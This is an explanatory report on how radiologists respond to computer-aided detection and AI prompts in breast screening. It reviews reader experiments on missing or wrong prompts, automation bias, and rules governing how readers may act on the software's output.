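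Older CAD did, however, mark some cancers that readers had missed. According to AuntMinnie's *CAD can boost double reading detection rate*, reviewers in the Oslo II screening study went back to the earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer. They judged that readers had overlooked nine cancers and that another 20 had shown slight signs worth acting on. CAD had marked all nine overlooked cancers and 18 of the other 20. These figures probably overstate how often CAD marks the cancers that readers miss, because they cover only cancers that people could see once they knew the outcome.

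A binding rule also works better when the AI and the radiologist raise false alarms about the same women. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule that recalls a woman if either the AI or the radiologist flags her. It proves that this rule performs best when the two scores are weakly correlated for women with cancer and strongly correlated for healthy women. The AI and the radiologist then catch different cancers but flag the same healthy women, so fewer healthy women are recalled in total.

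The pattern was the reverse in all three sets of mammograms, with higher correlations for cancers than for cases without cancer. The correlations were 0.40 for cancers and 0.09 for cases without cancer in the Atlanta data, 0.67 and 0.07 in the Stockholm data, and 0.45 and 0.29 in the Dutch data. These measures are rough, partly because the Stockholm radiologists recorded only yes or no.

In the Atlanta data, the radiologists flagged 76% of the test images with cancer, and the AI, at one setting, flagged 72%. If their errors had been independent, about 7% of the images with cancer would have been missed by both. The published results imply that the figure was about 14%. Their false alarms overlapped hardly more than they would by chance, so recalling whenever either the radiologist or the AI flagged an image would have meant recalling 47% of the images without cancer.

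Binding flags can be useful despite the overlap. Mastrianni and colleagues also simulated automatic recall in the Dutch data, with the AI's threshold set so that it flagged 5% of healthy women. The combination did better than a radiologist of average ability reading alone but worse than the AI alone, which was much more accurate than the radiologist on those mammograms.

### What a missing prompt is worth

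If cancer is less likely when there is no prompt, the no-downgrade rule makes a reader ignore that evidence. Alberdi and colleagues call acting on such evidence "normative reliance".

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence she gives up. It is easiest to use with odds, so that a 20% chance of cancer is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. After finding no prompt, the reader should multiply her odds by

(share of cancers with no prompt) ÷ (share of normal cases with no prompt)

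In the sample from Gilbert and colleagues, 108 of 312 cancer cases (35%) and 306 of 861 normal cases (36%) had no prompt, so a missing prompt was 0.97 times as likely in a cancer case as in a normal one. If a reader thought a woman had a 20% chance of cancer, about the average for recalled women in north-east Scotland, a missing prompt should lower that estimate to 19.6%, so the reader would lose almost no information by ignoring it.

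If a tool prompts 90% of cancers and the same 64% of normal cases, it leaves 10% of cancers and 36% of normal cases unprompted, a ratio of 0.28. When it gives no prompt, the reader's estimate of the chance of cancer should fall from 20% to 6.6%, which is enough to affect her decision. The table adds two AI systems, one from the Danish study and one from *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

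| Tool | Cancers with no flag | Normal cases with no flag | Odds multiplied by | 20% suspicion falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker, 1996 mammograms | 35% | 36% | 0.97 | 19.6% |
| Tool with 90% sensitivity | 10% | 36% | 0.28 | 6.6% |
| AI in Danish screening | 36% | 97.5% | 0.37 | 8.5% |
| AI in the cancer-enriched cohort | 16% | 71.5% | 0.23 | 5.4% |

The ImageChecker's poor result depends on which cancers are in the sample. It put a prompt on the tumour in 80 of the 85 cancers found at the 1996 screen. If all cancers were like those, a missing prompt would be strong evidence against cancer, and a 20% suspicion should fall to 4% or less. The objection therefore holds for cancers obvious enough for a screening programme to find at the time.

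A missing mark is weaker evidence against cancer when the suspected cancer is subtle. In the study by Brenner's team, CAD left 58% of the subtle cancers unmarked. A missing mark is most informative if the software never marks harmless areas that look similar. Even then, it justifies multiplying the odds of cancer by only 0.58, which lowers a 20% suspicion to 12.7%.

Whether a lower estimate justifies dropping the recall depends on how many false recalls a service would accept to find one cancer. At a 6.6% chance of cancer, keeping the recall means calling back about 14 healthy women for each woman with cancer. A service should keep the recall if it would accept 20 false recalls per cancer, but drop it if it would accept only ten. If the reader initially put the chance of cancer at only 5%, the tool with 90% sensitivity should lower it to 1.5%, and keeping the recall would mean about 67 false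 recalls per cancer. The case for letting her withdraw the recall is much stronger there, but only if the tool marks 90% of cancers that look so faint, and Brenner's figures suggest that older CAD did not.

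## Why a reader can obey the rule and still miss more cancers

The sensitivity formula in the previous section allowed for a first look that finds fewer cancers than unaided reading would. In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues conjectured three ways that a reader using CAD could miss a cancer she would have found alone, and they expected there to be others. They drew on their own studies of mammogram readers and on earlier research into pilots and other people who work with automated alerts.

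### Three routes to a missed cancer

Reduced search means the reader does not look at everything she should. She might pass quickly over a dense breast because the software will check it too, and miss a faint cluster of calcium specks that the software then fails to mark. False prompts can also reduce her search, even if she doesn't rely on the software, because each one takes time and concentration to dismiss and leaves less of both for later mammograms.

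In explicit diagnostic misuse, a reader sees the suspicious area but gives the prompts more weight than the designers intended when she judges it. Breaking the no-downgrade rule is one form of this. For example, she might change "recall" to "no recall" for a dense patch with no counterpart in the other breast because the patch has no prompt.

If the reader's decision threshold has risen, she still sees the area, but she needs stronger signs of cancer to recall a woman without a prompt. She no longer recalls a woman for a slightly blurred edge that would once have been enough.

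The no-downgrade rule only stops a reader from changing "recall" to "no recall". It has no effect if she never decided on recall, whether she overlooked the tumour or judged it by a stricter standard. A binding-flag rule blocks none of these three routes to a missed cancer if the computer did not flag the cancer. It could help some women whose cancers were flagged, since Alberdi and colleagues also describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which a reader dismisses a correct prompt because obviously false ones surround it.

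### A borderline case, step by step

*Computer-Aided Mammography* (Hartswood and Procter, 1999) describes a clinic where readers graded each finding from C1 (normal) to C5 (malignant) and recalled women with a finding of C3 ("equivocal") or higher. Suppose a woman at this clinic has a small cancer that looks like a hazy patch of tissue, and the software will not mark it.

1. Without CAD, the reader grades the patch C3 and recalls the woman. Further tests find the cancer.
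2. With CAD, the same reader sees the same patch and again thinks it equivocal. She knows that the prompts come next, so she provisionally decides on "no recall" and waits to see whether the software marks it.
3. No prompt appears. Nothing has added to her suspicion, so she leaves the decision as it is.
4. The woman goes back to routine screening with her cancer undetected.

The reader has never changed "recall" to "no recall", so she has not broken the rule. A log of her decisions would be identical to that of a reader who had overlooked the patch.

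| What happened with CAD | First look | Computer | Final decision | No-downgrade rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden change | Recall | No prompt | No recall | Broken |
| Raised threshold | No recall | No prompt | No recall | Obeyed |
| Reduced search | No recall | No prompt | No recall | Obeyed |

CAD tends to miss the cancers that readers find hard, so it is likely to give no prompt in these cases. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues doubt that an instruction could prevent the problem, since the reader may not know that her threshold has moved.

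A service that logged first-look decisions could still look for the effect across many cases by comparing how often a reader provisionally recalls women with and without CAD. A clearly lower rate with CAD would suggest that she had raised her threshold or was searching less, though it would not show whether she was missing cancers as a result. A more direct test would compare people who know that computer advice is coming with people who do not. *Automation Bias* (Gadala, 2017) used that design to study decisions about treating suspected glaucoma, an eye disease.

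### Why "complacency" is a poor name for this

People who study automation often attribute omission errors to complacency. According to the 2009 paper, researchers disagree about what the word means, but it usually suggests a contented user who is unaware of the danger and does not check the evidence properly. The reader in the borderline case did check the evidence, found the tumour and judged it as equivocal as she would have without the computer.

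A reader doesn't have to trust the software to be influenced by it. Alberdi and colleagues found signs of automation bias among readers who said they mistrusted CAD. Such mistrust seems to be common. The imaging researcher Robert Nishikawa told Radiology Today that experienced radiologists are often suspicious of CAD. But when a shadow is ambiguous and a reader has no better evidence, she may rely on a prompt she would normally discount. She may also feel less responsible for the decision because the software is checking the mammogram too, as people sometimes make less effort when they work in a group. And she needs very little trust in the prompts to postpone a difficult decision until they appear.

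Raising the threshold can even be sensible. Suppose a service can follow up only 500 recalls for every 10,000 women, and its reader already recalls 500 without CAD. If prompts lead her to recall 60 more women, she has to drop 60 others, and she will choose those who worry her least. If three of the added women and one of the dropped women have cancer, she finds two more cancers with the same number of recalls. Bornefalk's model supports this kind of trade, but the dropped woman who has cancer is worse off than she would have been without CAD.

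The reader can also drop too many women from recall. If she drops 150 instead of 60, and four of the 150 have cancer, she will find one cancer fewer than she did without CAD. A binding-flag rule could raise her threshold further if the limit on recalls stayed the same, because she could not refuse the extra recalls and would have to recall fewer other women.

A service that blames missed cancers on complacency will probably tell its readers to be more careful. That won't help much if they are already careful and are responding to a limit on recalls. The service would do better to check whether the women recalled because of the prompts are more likely to have cancer than the women its readers have stopped recalling.

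### Readers at work

Mark Hartswood, Rob Procter and their colleagues in Edinburgh studied how readers used PROMAM, a prompting system that was being developed for British screening and printed its prompts on paper. It searched only for clusters of microcalcifications and masses with ill-defined edges.

Hartswood and Procter asked three screening radiologists to think aloud while they examined 144 cases with prompts from PROMAM. One of them noticed some asymmetries that PROMAM had not marked, but she was not worried by them and spoke of the comfort of thinking "oh it's seen it and dismissed it". PROMAM did not check for asymmetry and marked asymmetries only by chance, so she could infer very little from the missing prompt.

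Another radiologist compared a prompt to a first reader's opinion. He might dismiss a doubtful feature if he were the first to see it, but not if someone else had already picked it out. Hartswood and Procter had heard about the reverse effect during fieldwork on ordinary reading, without prompts, in six British screening centres. One reader there said that second readers sometimes decide against a possible recall because the first reader "thought it was nothing". A missing prompt may have much the same effect as a colleague's "no recall".

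In *Prompting in practice*, Hartswood, Procter and Williams (1998) report a larger study that came closer to clinical conditions. Five radiologists from a Scottish screening centre read 2,002 archived cases, 102 of them with proven cancer. One radiologist read each batch of about 100 cases with prompts, and another read it without. The researchers observed every session and held 16 interviews after sessions with prompts. They had trained the radiologists to use prompts only as cues to look at an area, and to judge what they found there from the film alone. The radiologists also had to examine each film before looking at the prompt sheet, but they recorded a decision only after seeing both.

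In 11 of the 16 interviews, the radiologists said that prompts had affected at least one recall decision. Sometimes a prompt had, as intended, drawn attention to something they had overlooked. But one radiologist also described being undecided about a woman and recalling her because of a prompt. The same radiologist said that a missing prompt was reassuring, but added that it "might just be falsely reassuring sometimes".

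The recall records are consistent with these accounts. The radiologists with prompts recalled 69 women whom their counterparts passed, and the radiologists without prompts recalled 96 whom the others passed. The software had correctly marked the feature behind the recall for 35 of the 69 women and 31 of the 96. The radiologists with prompts therefore made fewer of these recalls only when the software had not correctly marked the feature, with 34 recalls against 65.

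A raised threshold, reduced search or the forbidden change from recall to no recall would each produce that pattern, and the study did not record the first-look decisions that could distinguish them. The comparison has other weaknesses. Different radiologists read the two versions of each batch. The radiologists with prompts themselves judged whether a prompt was correct, while the researchers and a radiologist made that judgment afterwards for the other group. The counts also do not show how many of these women had cancer.

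The same group later observed readers using the ImageChecker. *'Repairing' the Machine* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2003) reported on its use in a clinical trial, and *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) summarised about a month of observation in the trial and in everyday screening. The researchers filmed readers, asked them to think aloud and went back over difficult cases with them. According to the 2005 summary, some readers treated a missing prompt as evidence for "no recall", although they had been told to use CAD only to direct their attention. The summary does not give the number of readers, so it does not show how common this was.

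Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence, in the trial or in their own follow-up experiments, that missing prompts made readers pay less attention. This favours the explanations in which the reader sees the tumour but misjudges it. The finding is weaker evidence against the idea that readers search less than it seems, because a reader thinking aloud cannot mention a tumour she hasn't noticed.

### Ways to support the rule, and what they cost

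After the PROMAM study, Hartswood and Procter suggested that readers should have to decide before looking at the prompts, and that afterwards they should be able to change only decisions not to recall. This is the no-downgrade rule with a compulsory first decision. However, the 2009 paper warns that logging the first decision would not help if cancers were missed mainly because readers had raised their threshold for recall. It also warns that the extra step could add to the time pressure and make readers search even less thoroughly.

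Logging each first-look decision could add considerable work. Readers in the six centres typically examined 50 to 150 mammograms in a session, and some recorded their normal cases in batches instead of one at a time. If logging took ten seconds a case, it would add about 17 minutes to a session of 100. Researchers have often recorded first-look decisions, as Gilbert's team did with its old mammograms, but mainly to measure what readers changed after seeing the prompts. Such studies do not show whether a compulsory log makes readers more careful or more hurried in their first look during daily screening.

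Alberdi and colleagues suggest in the handbook chapter that the software could instead require readers to mark every feature they mean to consider before it shows any prompts. Unlike a log of decisions, these marks would show that the reader in the borderline case had seen the hazy patch and passed it, so a reviewer could rule out an oversight if the cancer later came to light. The software could also save her some work by leaving out prompts on areas she had already marked. But marking is cumbersome, and Alberdi and colleagues expect it to be hardest to enforce when readers are busy, which is also when they are most tempted to take any help available. They did not test the idea. In a related design, the software leaves the initial detection to the reader and helps only with interpretation. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes a study, conducted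 outside live screening, in which 12 readers compared this design with ordinary prompts on 200 cases.

Training is the only proposal here that researchers tried with screening radiologists, though they used archived films. The PROMAM course explained how the software worked, which lesions it might miss and where it tended to raise false alarms. The course helped the radiologists understand some prompts, but they still used prompts, or the lack of them, as evidence. Hartswood and colleagues concluded that asking radiologists not to do this was not enough, and that the habit might be involuntary. The study had five radiologists and no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the habit.

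The course also had an unwanted effect. After learning that a prompt's position could help explain a false alarm, some radiologists began to dismiss prompts because of their position or shape, with barely a glance at the film. One said that the software was "crying wolf" at the edge of the film, and worried about what would happen if a lesion ever appeared there. Hartswood and colleagues proposed more systematic training, with assessed reading sessions to teach radiologists to recognise when prompts were likely to sway them. Hartswood and Procter thought that developing good training might be as complex as developing the software.

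Experience alone may not teach a reader to look for cancers the software misses. If nine women in 1,000 have cancer and the software marks 90% of cancers, she will see an unmarked cancer only about once in 1,100 mammograms. If she reads it as normal, she may not find out for years. Meanwhile, she will have learned from hundreds of normal mammograms without prompts that a missing prompt is usually right.

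Planting cases would correct that imbalance. Alberdi and colleagues proposed slipping fictitious cases with wrong prompts into the normal workload occasionally, but often enough to remind readers of the software's mistakes. They thought this would probably work better than showing examples in training, but would be more controversial. Even one unprompted cancer planted in every 100 mammograms would make such cases about 11 times as common as in the example above. Readers might respond by recalling more women on slight suspicion, which could offset a raised threshold but would also produce more false alarms. Planted cases would also take up reading time, and a service would need a reliable way to remove them before sending recall letters. Alberdi and colleagues offered this, too, as an idea to consider, and no screening trial had tested it.

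## Experiments with wrong or missing prompts

The effect of wrong prompts is easier to study with old mammograms, because no woman is waiting for a result. Researchers can choose films whose outcomes they know, check where the software put its prompts, and see what professional readers do when it is wrong. The British experiments used film mammograms and a version of the ImageChecker that is more than 20 years old. Their figures are not error rates for current AI, but the experiments recorded in unusual detail which cancers readers missed.

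### A large trial with no average effect

*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) describes two experiments at five English screening centres. In the larger one, 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) read 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer. Screening had found 40 of the cancers, and the other 20 were interval cancers that the original readers had missed. Each reader read all the cases twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order. The team found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity.

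The smaller experiment gave the software a better chance to help readers. It used 120 cases, including 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed, and the researchers favoured cancers that the software had prompted when they chose the cases. Among 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%. Both gains fell just short of statistical significance.

The no-downgrade rule does not seem to have been in force. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, say that readers in the larger experiment had to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts, and then pay particular attention to the marked areas. They do not mention a ban on withdrawing a recall. Readers also gave only one decision per case in each session, so there was no recorded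 decision from before they saw the prompts to which such a ban could apply.

One explanation for the lack of an average effect is that readers ignored the prompts. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* by re-examining the individual decisions. Without CAD, readers got 741 of 2,994 decisions about cancers wrong. For 314 of those errors, the software had put a prompt on the tumour. If readers had acted on every correct prompt and otherwise read as before, their miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%.

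When CAD prompted the tumour, readers corrected 147 of the 314 wrong decisions, but they also got 113 decisions wrong that they had got right without CAD. When CAD missed the cancer, 73 decisions changed for the better and 89 for the worse. Overall, the net gain was 18 correct decisions in almost 3,000.

Much of this is ordinary inconsistency, since readers who see the same films twice will change some of their decisions even without a computer. But comparing the two groups of cancers suggests that the prompts mattered too. When a decision changed, the odds that it changed for the worse were about 1.6 times as high if the software had missed the cancer, and a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in 100. Among normal cases with no prompt, readers also made fewer false recalls with CAD, by six percentage points. So they had not ignored the software, and the absence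 of a prompt seems to have reassured them, rightly when the women were healthy.

The lost recalls do not prove that any reader broke the no-downgrade rule, because the decisions with and without CAD came from separate sessions. A reader who recalled a woman without CAD but not with it may have already decided against recall at the first look in the CAD session.

### Cancers that the software had missed

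The trial included too few cancers without a correct prompt to measure their effect well. For their 2004 paper, Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled another 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. They chose the cases so that the ImageChecker had missed 20 of the cancers, placing no prompt on nine and prompting only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial read the cases once, with prompts. The researchers did not tell them that the software would perform much worse than before, and kept the new set as similar to the old ones as they could so that readers would treat it the same way.

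These readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. To check whether this was because the films were difficult, the team had 19 other readers with similar experience read the same cases without CAD. The second group recalled 68% of the cancers.

Six of the most senior readers from the second group then looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. From their judgements, the team concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. For the other 24, average sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it.

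Later accounts give different figures for the cancers that had no prompt because some leave out four that the team excluded as probably invisible. The figures of 21% with CAD and 46% without it cover all nine cancers, while 33% and 54% cover the remaining five. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each group of cases.

| Cases | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, prompt on the tumour (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
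| Cancer, prompts only elsewhere (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no prompt (all 9 cases) | 21% | 46% |
| Cancer, no prompt (5 probably visible cases) | 33% | 54% |
| Normal, with a prompt (12 cases) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no prompt (18 cases) | 94% | 88% |

The 33% and 54% figures are the better measure of harm, since no reader can be expected to find an invisible tumour. The six excluded cancers are a little puzzling, though, because the published percentages imply that readers without CAD recalled these women almost half of the time, while readers with CAD recalled them only about a fifth of the time. Either some of the tumours were faintly visible, or something else on the films worried the readers. Leaving these cases out makes the estimated harm smaller.

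Five cancers are not many to base an estimate on, even with many readers, because recall varied a lot between cases. With CAD, one of the nine unprompted cancers was recalled by 16 of the 20 readers, but seven of the others were each recalled by two at most.

The lack of random assignment also weakens the comparison between the groups. The team added the second group only after seeing the first results, so it could not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The readers with CAD also did nine points worse on cancers with a correct prompt, although that difference could be due to chance.

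If all nine points came from a difference between the groups rather than from the prompts, missing prompts would explain about 12 of the 21 points lost on the five visible cancers, and misplaced prompts would explain only three or four of the points lost on the cancers with misplaced prompts. On this rough adjustment, mammograms with no prompts misled readers more than mammograms with prompts in the wrong places. That is plausible, because a misplaced prompt gives a reader some reason to keep looking at the film.

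Readers with CAD recalled fewer healthy women. The difference was significant only for normal cases without a prompt, where they falsely recalled 6%, compared with 12% in the other group. Some of the missed cancers were therefore a trade-off for fewer false alarms.

Few readers seem to have noticed how badly the software was doing. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, although the proportion had risen from about three in ten to two in three. Five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. A service that relied on its readers to report a decline in the software might therefore not learn of it for a long time.

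This experiment used the same instructions as the trial, so it did not test the no-downgrade rule either. The data do not distinguish recalls that readers withdrew from cancers that they did not recall at the first look.

### Effects on individual features

In *CAD in mammography* (2008), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, from the same research group, re-examined the paper forms from the 50-reader trial, on which readers had drawn each feature that caught their attention and graded how suspicious it was. Forms survived for 59 of the 60 cancers. All 50 readers had recalled the same 14 of these both with and without CAD, so the analysis concentrated on the other 45.

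An expert radiologist had identified 82 cancerous features on those 45 mammograms. The software had correctly prompted 48, given one the wrong type of prompt and left 33 unmarked. With CAD, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to grade a correctly prompted feature as suspicious, and 3.7 points less likely to do so for the other 34. Across all 82 features, the gain and the loss almost cancel, leaving an average fall of 0.4 points that could easily be due to chance. A similar average made CAD look harmless in the original trial.

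Readers were also 4.7 points less likely to mark the unprompted features at all. The forms don't show whether readers searched less and so noticed fewer of these features, or saw them but thought them harmless.

False prompts had a larger effect than correct ones. When readers could see a false prompt on a harmless area, they were 12.3 points more likely to mark that area and 4.9 points more likely to grade it as suspicious. For prompts on tumours, both increases were 2.8 points. One reason may be that readers had already spotted many of the tumours without help, which left less room for improvement.

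The figure of 13.5% for recalls made for the wrong area also comes from these 45 cases, and would probably be lower if it included the 14 cancers that everyone recalled. There were 196 such recalls in each condition, but only 78 involved the same reader and the same cancer both times. When a reader recalled a woman for the wrong area in one session, the reader picked out the real tumour in the other session about a quarter of the time and did not recall the woman about a third of the time.

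These recalls make it harder to count the cancers that a rule prevents readers from missing, because a woman recalled for a harmless shadow in one place may or may not have her tumour found in another. Alberdi and colleagues advise caution about the 13.5%, since they could have defined a correct identification differently and only one expert had located the tumours. They do not think this uncertainty affects their findings about prompts.

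### Weaker and stronger readers

Taylor's team found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed data from the same 50 readers in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013) and reached a different conclusion. They scored each reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity without CAD, minus one. A reader who recalled women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader 1. The readers' scores ran from 0.37 to 0.76.

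A cancer counted as difficult if at least half of the readers had missed it without CAD. For the 44 readers with lower scores, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six readers with the highest scores, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). Without CAD, those six had recalled the difficult cancers 40% of the time, compared with 29% for the other readers, so CAD removed most or all of their advantage.

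The harm was larger per decision but affected far fewer decisions. A gain of 1.6 points over nearly 2,000 decisions is about 32 extra correct recalls, while a loss of 14.5 points over 89 decisions is about 13 fewer. A screening service could gain or lose correct recalls overall, depending on how skilled its readers are and how many difficult cancers they see.

The exact figures are doubtful. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoff between strong and other readers after seeing where the estimated effect of CAD changed from help to harm. Choosing a cutoff this way tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups, and the usual confidence intervals do not account for that. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and the finding about strong readers depends on six people.

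Luck is another possible explanation. The six readers earned their high scores in the sessions without CAD, so some may have had good days and would have done worse the next time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence, because the readers' scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity. The choice of cancers should also have worked in the opposite direction. A cancer counted as difficult because many readers had missed it without CAD, so chance alone would tend to make results on those cancers slightly better in the sessions with CAD.

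In the analysis of individual features, the best 10–20% of readers also seemed to do worse with CAD, even on some correctly prompted tumours. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may mainly distract such readers. The data come from the same trial, so this is not independent confirmation.

If strong readers miss difficult cancers because they withdraw recalls, the no-downgrade rule preserves the recalls most worth keeping. The trial cannot show whether this happened. A binding-flag rule would have helped little with these 15 cancers, because the software correctly prompted only four of them.

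### Unmarked areas in other experiments

In the British experiments, the cancers without prompts were also the harder ones. Zheng, Swensson and colleagues (2004), in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses*, avoided this problem by changing the prompts. According to a handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues, seven radiologists interpreted digitised mammograms in five conditions, one without prompts and four with prompts that had different combinations of missed tumours and false marks.

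When the prompts became both less sensitive and less specific, the radiologists missed more cancers in the areas without prompts. Tumour difficulty is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers had altered the prompts, not the tumours. Zheng's team concluded that good prompts could improve performance considerably, but that prompts with a poor combination of misses and false marks could harm it in both prompted and unprompted areas. The experiment included only seven radiologists, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

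Stephen Taplin and his colleagues at a health research centre in Seattle ran a larger comparison, which Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reported in December 2006. Nineteen radiologists read 341 screening mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. Of the women screened, 114 developed breast cancer within a year and 113 during the following year. The other 114 remained cancer-free for two years.

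CAD hardly changed overall sensitivity for cancers that appeared within a year (63.2% without it, 62% with it). For cancers the software had marked, sensitivity was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it, but for unmarked cancers it fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. Patient Care reports a similar pattern for cancers that appeared later.

A general reluctance to recall women would probably have reduced the radiologists' detection of marked cancers too, but only their detection of unmarked cancers fell. The same people read with and without CAD, so Taplin's result also avoids the group differences that weaken the British follow-up. The drop was about seven points, a third of the 21 points in that experiment. The smaller figure seems the safer guide to the effect of film-era CAD, although the two studies used different sets of cancers.

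In Taplin's study, too, the cancers lost with CAD were accompanied by slightly fewer false alarms. Taplin said radiologists might have been deferring to the software's interpretation over their own, and asked whether it could do harm.

The accounts of these two experiments do not mention a rule against withdrawing a recall. Like the British work, the experiments measure what happens when readers have CAD, however they choose to use it. Testing the rule would require comparing readers who are allowed to withdraw a recall with readers who are not.

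### Wrong suggestions from AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions that appear to come from an AI system. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested the categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The suggestions were correct for all 10 mammograms in an opening practice set and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

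Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. These drops are far larger than any in the film-era experiments, but they compare cases with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without AI. Choosing the wrong category also does not always change whether a woman is recalled.

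Experience gave readers some protection here, while in the British trial the strongest readers seemed to lose the most. Both findings can be true because years of practice are not the same as measured ability, and because resisting an obviously wrong category is easier than holding on to a faint suspicion when the software has marked nothing.

The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. A binding-flag rule would make experienced readers follow such suggestions too.

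### From test sets to screening

Cancers made up a third of the cases in the 50-reader trial, half in its follow-up and two-thirds in Taplin's study, compared with under 1% in English screening. Alberdi and colleagues cite research in which radiologists judged images differently depending on how common disease was in the set, and another study in which mammogram readers' accuracy in tests was only weakly related to their accuracy in the clinic. Readers with and without CAD saw the same proportion of cancers, so that proportion alone cannot explain the difference between them, but it could make the difference larger or smaller than it would be in a clinic.

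The test conditions also differed from those in a clinic, where readers can often compare a mammogram with earlier ones, consult the woman's records or discuss a difficult case with a colleague. Readers in the British trial worked as though they were reading alone. They also had little time to learn how the software usually performed. More experience with it might have made them either more wary of a missing prompt or more comfortable with it.

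The 1996 mammograms that Gilbert and colleagues used came closer to ordinary screening, with 315 cancers among 10,096 cases. Their eight readers trained for two months on sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, to get them used to dismissing prompts when cancer is uncommon. The readers recalled 29 of the 193 cancers that had no prompt on them. The researchers took this as a sign that missing prompts had not misled the readers, but without an unaided reading by the same people, we can't tell whether they would otherwise have recalled more of these cancers.

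Nobody acted on the readers' decisions in these experiments, so recalling a healthy woman did not frighten her or take up a clinic appointment, and missing a cancer did not endanger anyone. This may be why readers without CAD in the British follow-up recalled 14% of the normal cases, far more than a European screening programme normally would.

Whether relying on missing prompts is worthwhile depends heavily on the false-recall rate. Suppose 10,000 women are screened, 80 of them have cancer, and the software leaves 36% of normal mammograms and 10% of cancers without a prompt. If missing prompts caused the whole difference between the two groups in the follow-up, the follow-up's figures for visible cancers imply that readers would miss 1.7 more cancers and make 214 fewer false recalls, or about 127 fewer for each additional cancer missed.

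Readers in a real programme have fewer false recalls to avoid. If missing prompts cut the recall rate among unprompted healthy women from 4% to 2%, instead of from 12% to 6%, readers would avoid about 42 false recalls for each cancer lost. If the software also left 35% of cancers unprompted, as it did in the 1996 films, they would avoid about 12. A service willing to make 20 false recalls to find one more cancer would reject the trade only in the last case.

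## Experiments on when and how prompts are shown

The no-downgrade rule requires readers to look at the mammogram without prompts first, and some current American software no longer offers this step. The loss matters more if people find more cancers when they look before seeing the prompts. Most experiments that tested this directly used students and other untrained volunteers, because a fair test requires thousands of images and few radiologists have the time.

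### Why rare cancers are easy to miss

People miss a target more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Wolfe later proposed that people who rarely find a target give up on each image sooner and also want stronger evidence before they report one. This higher threshold for reporting is not caused by computer aid.

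The effect also occurs outside laboratories. Kunar describes a study in which researchers slipped known cancers into ordinary clinical reading, and trained readers missed them 30% of the time.

Wrong prompts also seem to do more harm when the target is rare. Drew and colleagues, whose work Kunar summarises, found this when they had people search for a letter T among Ls. This is a reason to distrust test sets in which a third or a half of the women have cancer.

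### Prompts at once, on request or after a first look

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that volunteers missed far more cancers when a prompt was missing or in the wrong place. In a 2022 study, Kunar tested whether showing the prompts differently would help.

Kunar ran two experiments at the University of Warwick, each with 20 volunteers whose average age was 19. None had training in reading mammograms. Kunar pasted images of four real cancers onto normal mammograms, then taught the volunteers what to look for. In each condition, they judged whether a cancer was present or absent in 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained one.

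The prompts were red boxes. Of the 100 cancers, 60 had a box in the right place, 20 had a box somewhere else and 20 had no box. Of the 900 normal mammograms, 225 had a box in a random place and 675 had none. The volunteers knew that boxes could be misplaced or missing, but nobody told them whether their answers were right.

Every volunteer did one session with the boxes on the screen from the start and another in which they first answered without them. In the first experiment, they could then ask to see the boxes. In the second, the boxes always appeared after the first answer, and the volunteers had to answer again.

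| Experiment | When the boxes appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | At once | 26% | 30% |
| First | On request | 32% | 17% |
| Second | At once | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second | Always after a first look | 21% | No significant difference |

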